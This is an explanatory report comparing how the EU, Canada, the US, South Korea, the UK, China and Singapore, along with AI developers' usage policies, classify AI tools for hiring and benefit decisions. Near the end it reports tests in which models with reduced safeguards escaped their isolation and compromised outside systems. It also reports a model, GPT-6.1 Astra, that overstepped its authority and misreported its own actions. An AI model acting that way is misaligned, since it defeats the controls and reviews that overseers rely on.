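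The exception for patterns gives AI a larger role, because its output can lead someone to reconsider a decision. The standard example is a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. If the teacher marked two similar essays very differently, the system can point out and explain the difference so that a person can review the grades. It is not allowed to work out marking criteria from old essays and use them to propose new grades.

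Preparatory work comes before the assessment and includes indexing, searching and linking files. Output is harder to call preparatory the closer it is to the final decision. For example, an official who receives a recommendation may only have to agree with it, while one who receives the text of the rules still has to apply them.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. A system that assesses the risk of a shipment from its contents and route is not profiling, because it evaluates goods. Grouping people by age isn't necessarily profiling either, but it is if the system draws conclusions about them from the grouping. The hiring check in the table does not qualify for an exception because it profiles the recruiters, even though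 its purpose is to audit their decisions.

The Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so a provider can't get its system out of the high-risk class by showing that it rarely makes mistakes. By contrast, Bara's framework lets a task move to a more permissive tier on the strength of a good record.

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its assessment before it places the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can request the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

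In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, more than 100 civil society organisations asked them to remove the provision that lets providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk. Their objection is reasonable, because a provider saves money by finding that an exemption applies. The alternative, having an authority approve each exemption in advance, would delay even a tool that only converts file formats. The public register is a compromise, but it helps only with systems that providers admit fall under Annex III.

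### One hiring product in three versions

Suppose a provider sells software that helps employers process job applications. The first version sorts files by format and converts them all to text. The second summarizes each application. The third ranks the candidates.

| Question | Sorts files | Summarises applications | Ranks candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice? | No | No | No |
| Safety component? | No | No | No |
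| Listed use? | Yes, it handles job applications | Yes | Yes |
| Profiles applicants? | No | Depends on the summary | Yes |
| Does an exception apply? | Yes | Possibly, for plain extraction | No |
| Result | Not high-risk, but the provider must register it | Unclear | High-risk |

In a draft, the European Commission gives converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as examples of preparatory work. It also exempts software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, but its reason is unclear because it calls this a narrow procedural task while citing the provision on preparatory work.

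The third version is clearly high-risk. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system compares CVs with a job description and produces a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters may override the list, but they use it as a main input for their decisions.

A tool that summarises job applications is hard to classify because the Commission gives no example of one. Software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk class, but a tool that writes a profile of an applicant's competences is high-risk if the profile affects who reaches the shortlist. A summary could resemble either. If the software copies the same items from every application, such as employers, dates and degrees, the provider has a good case for an exception. If it describes the applicant's "relevant strengths", it evaluates the person, so it is probably profiling and therefore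 high-risk.

Even a summary without praise or criticism can influence the result. If an applicant's covering letter explains a three-year gap in employment as time spent caring for a parent, a summary that mentions the gap but omits the explanation could keep the applicant from getting an interview. Writing a free-form summary always involves deciding what to leave out, so a cautious provider would treat such summaries as high-risk unless the final guidelines state otherwise.

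### Human review does not lower the class

The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might require a recruiter to approve every rejection. The European Commission takes the view that the tool would still be high-risk, because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. How people use a system can, however, serve as evidence that its task is procedural or preparatory.

Providers can fairly object that the law puts a product that ranks job applicants in the same class even when employers use it very differently. One employer might have two recruiters read every application before they see the ranking, while another might automatically reject the bottom half, which is clearly more dangerous.

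However, the studies of automation bias described earlier support the Commission. If a promise of human review were enough for an exemption, every provider would make one, and most would have no control over how carefully their customers kept it. The Commission's draft gives the example of a background-checking tool that labels some applicants "high risk". A caseworker formally reviews their files, but employers may exclude these applicants before anyone opens the files.

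### Agents judged by their joint purpose

A provider could also split the ranking tool into several agents. One extracts skills from CVs, another compares those skills with the job description, and a third offers interviews to everyone above a threshold. The first and third might each qualify for an exception if sold alone, because extracting data and scheduling interviews are procedural tasks.

Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess the three agents as one system, because together they influence who gets the job. Even an agent that meets one of the four conditions loses its exemption if it is part of such a group. A function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed results into the decision. An agent that only sends an email to confirm that an application has arrived would probably remain exempt.

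This rule closes a loophole and fits Spera's proof about combinations of agents, but it is harder to apply when nobody designed the group as a whole. For example, an employer might buy the three agents from three companies and connect them itself. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer could become the provider of a hiring system even if it wrote no code.

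When a customer turns a product into a high-risk system, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not use its product this way. An employer that did so anyway would have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them, so it should probably choose a product whose provider supports the use it plans.

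### General-purpose systems

Many employers have a general-purpose AI assistant and can ask it to rank CVs. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. If the provider markets it as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. That would make the assistant high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

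To prevent this, a provider has to exclude the use clearly and specifically, and everything else it publishes has to match the exclusion. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. If the terms prohibit use in hiring but an advertisement shows a recruiter using the assistant to choose between candidates, the advertisement counts against the provider.

Providers have a reasonable legal argument against this part of the draft. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately. A provider that says little about hiring could argue that the Commission is using foreseeability to extend the intended purpose beyond what the provider specified. The Commission can reply that "suitable for any task" is itself a specification that includes hiring. This reply is convincing when a product is advertised in those words, but less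 so when the provider merely failed to list every prohibited use.

People affected by these systems worry that a provider can keep its assistant out of the high-risk class by writing careful exclusions, even if it knows that many customers use it to rank applicants. The duties then fall on employers, who may not realise that they have become providers under Article 25. A small business filling one position is unlikely to prepare technical documentation before it uses a chatbot to rank 40 CVs.

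### Where the guidelines stand

The consultation was due to close on June 23, 2026, but the Commission extended it to July 23, according to Secure Privacy. The Commission planned to consider the responses and adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It had apparently not adopted them by early December, so the answers on human review, groups of agents and general-purpose systems could still change.

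The law has changed since the draft guidelines appeared in May. The final guidelines will have to reflect the narrower definition of a safety component. They also need to correct the cutoff date for existing products. The draft requires a product to have been on the market before August 2, 2026 to receive special treatment, but the July amendment moved the cutoff to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply.

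### What high-risk status requires

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must show that the systems are safe enough. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events and to be accurate and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an outside body to carry it out.

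Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The human oversight measures required by Article 14 of the AI Act must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

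In the hiring example, the provider would have to show recruiters what the ranking is based on and let them change the ranking. The employer would have to choose recruiters who know the job well enough to disagree with the ranking, and tell applicants that it uses the system. If the employer used such a system on its own staff, it would also have to tell them and their representatives.

Article 14 mentions automation bias but sets no limit on how many errors reviewers may miss. An employer could measure how many its recruiters miss by planting wrong rankings in their queue, like the planted requests described earlier.

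The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

| System | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |

Products already on the market by the relevant date do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A provider that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version in 2028. How long this exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change, which is hard to say for software whose underlying model may change twice a year. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

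### The separate limit on automated decisions

EU law already limits automated hiring, ahead of the AI Act's rules on it, which apply from 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it in force. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

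Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse.

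For years, companies could argue that Article 22 didn't apply if a person or another company formally made the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA sells banks scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a debt. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

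The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because only the lender would be responsible for the decision, and it might not know how SCHUFA, the German credit agency, had calculated the score.

The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a hiring score. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The recruiter makes a real choice among those 20, but the other 380 people are rejected because of the ranking alone, so for them the decision looks fully automated. If the employer buys the scores from an outside company, that company may also be making decisions under Article 22.

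Human review can therefore take hiring decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the ranking tool remains high-risk under the AI Act with or without that review. If a recruiter reads all 400 applications, has the authority to depart from the ranking and regularly does so, the decisions are probably not "solely" automated, so Article 22 wouldn't apply. If the recruiter approves the ranking without reading the applications, the employer may be violating Article 22.

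## How other countries classify the same tasks

Outside the European Union, the same AI system can fall into a different legal class, or into none. The EU's AI Act classifies a system that a private employer uses to rank job applicants as high-risk. It also classifies a system that a public office uses to recommend refusing benefit claims as high-risk, even though an official makes the final decision. Other countries disagree about whether either task needs special rules, and about how much the official's review should count.

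### Canada's score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include recommending to an officer whether to approve or deny benefits, and filtering résumés. The directive binds only about 97 federal institutions, so a private employer can rank applicants without following it. Under a narrower rule in Ontario, private employers with at least 25 employees have had to say in public job advertisements since January 2026 whether they use AI to screen applicants.

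The directive also applies to systems that don't use AI. It covers a hand-coded points system that replaces an officer's judgment, but not a program that turns away people under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit. It also covers pilot projects whose results affect real claimants.

In Canada, the department that uses an AI system classifies it. Staff complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer can add points. The middle column gives invented scores for a hypothetical system, built by a department, that recommends refusing Employment Insurance claims.

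| Risk area | Example score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 92 | 169 |

The example's raw score is 54 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high). A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III, and above 75 per cent is Level IV (very high).

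The department can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation, such as consulting the people affected, checking data quality and offering a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more), it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. In the example, this lowers the score to 78.2, or 46 per cent, and moves the system down to Level II.

That drop in level can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets systems at Levels I and II decide without direct human involvement, but requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. With 61 mitigation points, the department would have to leave refusals to an officer, but one more point would allow it to let the system refuse claims alone, even if that point came from a privacy measure that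 did nothing to prevent wrong refusals.

Other requirements increase with the level. In the 2023 text, outside experts must review any system above Level I, and the department's most senior official must approve a Level III system. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The level still determines the type of expert review and how much people must be involved.

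Adding up points lets low scores offset high ones, as averaging does in a company's risk tiers. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would reach only 31 per cent, or Level II, though real systems would score something in the other areas. The data questions carry more points than the questions about harm to people, which is odd. Staff who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level.

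The department must repeat the assessment before launch and publish the result, which is a partial remedy because outsiders can then challenge it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes, for example, a tool that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload. The tool scored 30 on an earlier version of the questionnaire and was at Level I, so it needed no expert review.

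If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take measures against the institution or individual officials under the law on government finances. The department doesn't face a fine like those in EU law.

### The US test of a "principal basis"

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, safety, and access to employment or government services. The White House list of memoranda through June 2026 contains no replacement, and the government's personnel office was still applying M-25-21 in late August.

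The memorandum doesn't cover benefit decisions by state governments or private employers, though ordinary anti-discrimination law does apply to private employers. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used as a principal basis for deciding eligibility for a federal benefit, such as veterans' disability compensation. Federal hiring is also among the 15 categories with this presumption.

The agency classifies its own use. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. If it does, the agency must:

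- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment

An agency that doesn't comply must safely stop using the AI function. However, its chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The memorandum also exempts limited pilots from the minimum requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them, whereas Canada's directive applies to a pilot as soon as it affects real people. The U.S. memorandum gives the public no new rights, so a claimant who loses a benefit has to rely on other laws to challenge the decision.

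### When an official's review is independent

Whether a recommendation is a "principal basis" depends on what the official does with it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. His August 27 memorandum advises on federal jobs, but the same reasoning could apply to benefits.

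In Kupor's view, ranking applicants is typically not high-impact if an official reviews the evidence, can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's own answers, and justifies the result from that record. The official's signature alone is not enough. The agency should treat the use as high-impact if the official merely repeats the AI's reasons for an adverse recommendation, or if nobody can review how the system produced a score.

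Under this test, two agencies can correctly classify the same software differently. At one agency, an official reads a veteran's medical evidence and writes an independent reason for refusing the claim. At the other, an official copies the system's reason into the file. Only the second agency would have to meet the minimum requirements.

OPM wanted to encourage agencies it considered too cautious, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step, but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being classified as high-impact. To him, the most striking example was the treatment of tools that assess individual applicants, because their summaries and recommendations are likely to influence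 the hiring decision.

His objection is strong because agencies adopt these tools partly to save reading time. At ten minutes a file, reading all 400 applications in the earlier hiring example would take 67 hours, so the ranking would save little time. If officials read only the top 20, the ranking is, by Kupor's reasoning, a principal basis for rejecting the rest. A tool that points to the exact evidence for each requirement could shorten the reviews without replacing them, but the agency would have to show that officials check that evidence.

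An agency that decides its tool is not high-impact is also exempt from M-25-21's requirements to test and monitor the tool. Testing and monitoring might reveal that officials approve whatever the tool suggests. Kupor partly addresses this by requiring quality checks on some screening tools. His model form for recording a classification also commits the agency to reconsider the classification if an audit shows that the officials' review isn't working.

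### South Korea's "high-impact" category

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to private companies. The Act and its enforcement decree have been in effect since January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Under the Act, high-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in areas the law lists. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's guideline covers recruitment and public services.

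In Korea, checking whether a service falls in a listed area is only the first step of the assessment. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a legal guide, advises companies to also record how the service affects people, how often harm may occur, and how they use the output in a real decision. In the EU, by contrast, a listed use is high-risk unless the provider can show that one of four exceptions applies.

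Companies assess for themselves whether their systems are high-impact. If they can't decide, they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation, according to the Korean law firm BKL, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. This would help the ranking tool's vendor because official sources conflict. The law lists recruitment, but ZUM News reports that the government has said only vehicles with at least Level 4 automation (able to drive themselves without a human driver in set conditions) currently meet the high-impact threshold. The vendor would probably classify its tool as high-impact if it relied on the list alone, but not if it relied on the government's statement.

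The same uncertainty affects the benefits system. The reason for the narrow reading may be that a driverless car acts without waiting for a person, while recruiters and officials usually make the final decision. If so, a promise of human review could keep many hiring and benefits tools out of the category. A company should ask the ministry before assuming this, because the Act requires human supervision of high-impact AI, so a system can have human review and still be in the category.

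The law regulates AI developers and businesses that use a developer's AI to provide products or services, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. On that description, the company selling the ranking tool has the duties, but an employer that only uses it to fill its own vacancies may not. In the EU, both would have duties.

Businesses that provide high-impact AI must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, they must also be able to explain the system's results, main criteria and training data as far as technically feasible.

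The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small by EU standards. A business that breaches the high-impact duties can be fined only if it disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct the breach. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The suspension lasts at least a year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

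### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that could apply to the ranking tool. Since October 2025, state civil rights regulations have applied employment discrimination law to automated systems that make hiring decisions or help people make them, so a recruiter's review doesn't exempt the tool. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

The other set of rules comes from California's privacy agency, which approved it on July 24, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *What You Need to Know About California's Finalized CCPA Amendments* (2025). From January 1, 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must give notice beforehand and explain its use on request. Applicants can also opt out, except with some hiring tools. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human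 decision-making, so they don't cover an employer whose recruiter understands the ranking, considers it along with other information, and has the authority to change the result. Violations can cost about $2,700 each, or about $8,000 if intentional. Neither set of rules covers a public benefits office's recommendation to refuse a claim.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied more broadly, to systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. It would cover both tasks, even with a person in charge. The Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. However, lawmakers postponed the start to June 30, 2026, and continued to debate a replacement, so employers can't rely on the 2024 text to determine their current duties.

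### Britain, China and Singapore

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new rules, in force since February 2026, apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit clearly counts, and rejecting a job applicant normally does.

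The organisation using the system must judge whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If not, it must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act generally permits such decisions, which the old law prohibited by default, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data. A disability claim based on medical records therefore gets more protection than most job applications. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

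The wording leaves a lot to judgment. A draft impact assessment published in May by the British data protection regulator cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026). The regulator was updating its guidance partly to clarify when a decision counts as solely automated.

China has a similar rule in Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Organisations must also assess the impact on personal information before using it for automated decisions. The rule makes no exception for AI agents, so it can apply to an agent that ranks applicants or refuses claims on its own. Companies that commit serious violations face fines of up to 50 million yuan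 or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Public bodies face orders to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face discipline.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI instead apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They normally wouldn't cover an employer's internal ranking agent, but they could cover a public chatbot that only gives general career advice. The measures mainly regulate the content and security of services, so the fact that they don't cover an agent doesn't mean its task is safe.

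Singapore's framework for AI agents is not legally binding. A company can use the framework's risk factors to classify either task, but no regulator checks the result. Other laws still apply. For example, the Personal Data Protection Act covers private employers that handle applicants' data, but not public agencies.

### The two tasks compared

The EU row in the table reflects the postponement the European Parliament approved on June 16, 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports. The US row reflects OPM's August guidance on federal hiring.

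| Rules | Ranking applicants for a private employer | Recommending refusal of a benefit | Who classifies | Does human review change the class? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk; duties from December 2027 | High-risk; duties from December 2027 | Provider | No | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Canada's directive | Not covered | Covered in federal institutions; Level I to IV | Department | It stays covered | Administrative measures |
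| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not covered | Presumed high-impact in federal agencies | Agency | Yes, if the official's own review justifies the decision | Agency must stop using the AI function |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Listed area, but class unclear | Listed area, but class unclear | Business; ministry can confirm | Possibly | Fine of up to 30 million won, currently suspended |
| California's privacy rules | Covered from January 2027 if the tool substantially replaces human decisions | Not covered | Employer | Yes | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
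| UK data protection law | Covered if no meaningful human involvement | Same, with tighter limits on health data | Employer or public body | Yes | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| China's Article 24 | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Same | Employer or public body | It removes the right to refuse | Fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for companies |
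| Singapore's framework | No legal class | No legal class | Organisation, voluntarily | No legal effect | None |

### A system, a decision or an action

These rules classify different things. The EU classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a vendor can work out the class before its first sale. Canada also scores a system, but for a particular administrative use. A department that extends the system to another service has to review the assessment. M-25-21 classifies a use of AI, so the classification depends on how the agency works as well as on the software.

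British law classifies each decision separately. Suppose two officials use the same tool. One reads the claimant's evidence before refusing the claim, while the other accepts the tool's recommendation to refuse after five seconds. The second refusal may be solely automated even though the first isn't. This matches the protection to how each claim was handled, but the vendor can't know in advance whether a decision will count as solely automated, and the public body needs records of how its officials reached each decision.

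None of these laws sorts an agent's individual actions into tiers, as Dayos did for its IT help desk. A benefits agent might read a claim, request medical records, draft a refusal and send the letter. The rules on automated decisions focus on the refusal, but the agent could also do serious harm by sending the medical records to the wrong address. Privacy law may punish that mistake afterwards, but to prevent it, the public body still has to limit what the agent can send and to whom, even if the law puts the system in a low class.

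### Whether to trust the reviewer

Laws that take human review into account reward organisations for doing it well. A British employer whose recruiters carefully read every application avoids the duties for solely automated decisions, while an EU provider's ranking tool stays in the same risk class even when it is sold to equally careful employers. If review prevents errors, the British approach avoids imposing extra duties on employers who already review carefully.

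It also rewards organisations for overstating the quality of their review. In Chanda and colleagues' study, even physicians who had already answered correctly often switched to the AI's wrong answer. A benefits official who sees the recommendation before reading the claim has not yet formed a judgment, and may sincerely write an independent-sounding reason for a refusal that the AI suggested.

The EU and Canada avoid this problem when they decide whether their rules apply, because a system that recommends refusals is covered no matter who signs them. The drawback is that a careful office has to do the same paperwork as a careless one. Where a system's class depends on human review, a regulator could ask for results from tests with planted errors instead of relying on the written reasons in the file. If officials adopted most of the planted refusals, their office could hardly argue that they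 were deciding the claims independently.

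## Rules set by AI companies and attempts at common industry standards

An AI developer's rules can cover tasks that no special law does. For example, private employers in the United States can rank job applicants with AI without following the federal memorandum on high-impact AI. But if an employer's ranking tool runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review the ranking before the employer acts on it, and requires the employer to tell applicants that it used AI. The policy applies to everyone who uses the company's models, including those who use them through another firm's product.

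### Where a developer can set limits

A developer first decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate precautions for research, internal use and release to customers. Precautions before release matter because an unreleased model can do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being instructed to target it, parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

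After a model is released, its usage policy sets out what customers may do with it. The policy binds customers like a contract term, so the model may still carry out a prohibited request.

Developers also set rules in the software itself through default permissions, the settings a product starts with. Claude Code asks for approval by default, while OpenClaw sent the Virginia Tech students' emails without showing a draft. New Claude Code users mostly keep the default, so the developer largely decides how much autonomy beginners give the tool.

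Contracts can loosen a company's public rules as well as tighten them. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and it lets some security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners for particular uses. Readers can't tell from the public policy alone which rules these customers follow.

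### Medical and financial advice under three policies

When a start-up builds an advice app on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whether anyone has to check the app's advice depends on which company's model it uses. This applies, for example, if the app tells one user to halve the dose of a blood-pressure medicine, and another to sell a bond fund and buy shares in a named company.

Anthropic's policy, in force since November 12, 2026, treats both answers as high-risk recommendations. These include adjusting a dose in medicine and, in finance, personal recommendations to buy or sell specific investments and advice on someone's own taxes. A qualified person must review the recommendation before the user receives it, must have the authority to change it, and remains responsible for it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the answer, plus a licence where the law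 requires one. The start-up must also tell the user that AI produced the advice. It doesn't need a reviewer when its AI explains how bond funds work in general or helps someone understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule depends on licensing law, which varies by place. In most US states, for example, a person can prepare tax returns for pay without a state licence, so a tax app might need a reviewer under Anthropic's policy but not under this clause of OpenAI's. OpenAI also leaves "appropriate involvement" undefined. It could mean that a doctor checks every answer, or that one helped design the app and audits it monthly.

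A separate OpenAI rule prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine and finance without human review. It would apply if the app sold the fund itself.

In sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance, Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires a person to supervise any automated decision that could seriously harm someone's rights. Advice that the user is free to ignore isn't obviously a decision, so the start-up could apparently give both answers without a reviewer, as long as it broke no law and didn't deceive users about its expertise. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a separate set of health models, also prohibits misleading claims of expertise.

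| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy forbids | Giving the advice without review and disclosure | Offering a tool for licensed advice without a professional; high-stakes actions without human review | Harmful automated decisions without supervision; deceptive claims of expertise |
| Who must review the advice | A person qualified in the field, with a licence if the law requires one | A licensed professional, if the advice requires a licence | No reviewer specified for advice |
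| Possible penalties | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination | Loss of access or other penalties | Restrictions on AI products or on the Google account |

People who ask about their own health are in a different position. OpenAI's 2025 wording prohibited the "provision of tailored advice" that requires a licence, and many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that it kept answering them. The current wording is clearer because it covers only tools that advise others. Anthropic's policy refers to users who "provide" a recommendation, which suggests that a patient can ask Claude about a rash without finding a doctor first, but the policy does not address this case directly.

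### What a developer can enforce

All three companies monitor how people use their products. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and its products can block some answers as the model produces them. OpenAI lets customers appeal against a penalty. Google also allows appeals, combines automated detection with human review, and notifies users of confirmed violations, according to its help page about the policy, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

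Monitoring works best for violations that are visible in the request, such as asking for malicious code. The requirement to have a qualified reviewer is much harder to enforce. A developer can see that a start-up's app sent a question about a blood-pressure dose and received an answer, but any review by a doctor takes place in the start-up's own software. To check it, the developer would usually have to ask for records or wait for a complaint. Anthropic's definition of a reviewer is the most precise of the three, but a start-up could breach the requirement for months without sending a suspicious request.

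Penalties can also be too severe. In late November 2026, Google's suspension of a developer's account caused a public outcry, and other developers questioned whether to use Google's AI with their main accounts. Google then changed the terms of Antigravity, its coding tool, so that a user who breaks them loses access only to the tool, not to the whole account, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The help page on the general policy still lists account restrictions as a possible result of repeated violations. A person who could lose years of email over a coding tool has good reason to avoid it, even if they intend to follow the rules.

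Usage policies also allocate blame. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the 2025 changes essentially as an attempt to limit liability, since the tools went on answering the same questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as shifting the burden to users in this way. The rules can still be useful, because a start-up that knows it will be held responsible for a wrong dose has a reason to hire a doctor, but they don't assure patients that it has done so.

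### GPT-6.1 Astra: when the model decides

Developers classify tasks in their usage policies, but they can also decide that a model isn't fit to do any of them for customers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

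According to the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

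The decision did not depend on any particular task. Suppose a company uses an agent to grant refunds of up to $100. The severity and reversibility of a refund are the same whichever model runs the agent, so a table of task tiers would put refunds in the same tier for both models. But the tier's limits assume that the agent stops when it lacks permission. A model that finds another way to make the payment breaks that assumption. If it then reports that it followed the procedure, the reviewer has no reason to intervene, so each fault makes the other more dangerous.

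A good result for one version of a model did not carry over to the next. GPT-6 Astra had a clean record in the OpenAI test described earlier, but its successor was more capable and less likely to stay within its authority.

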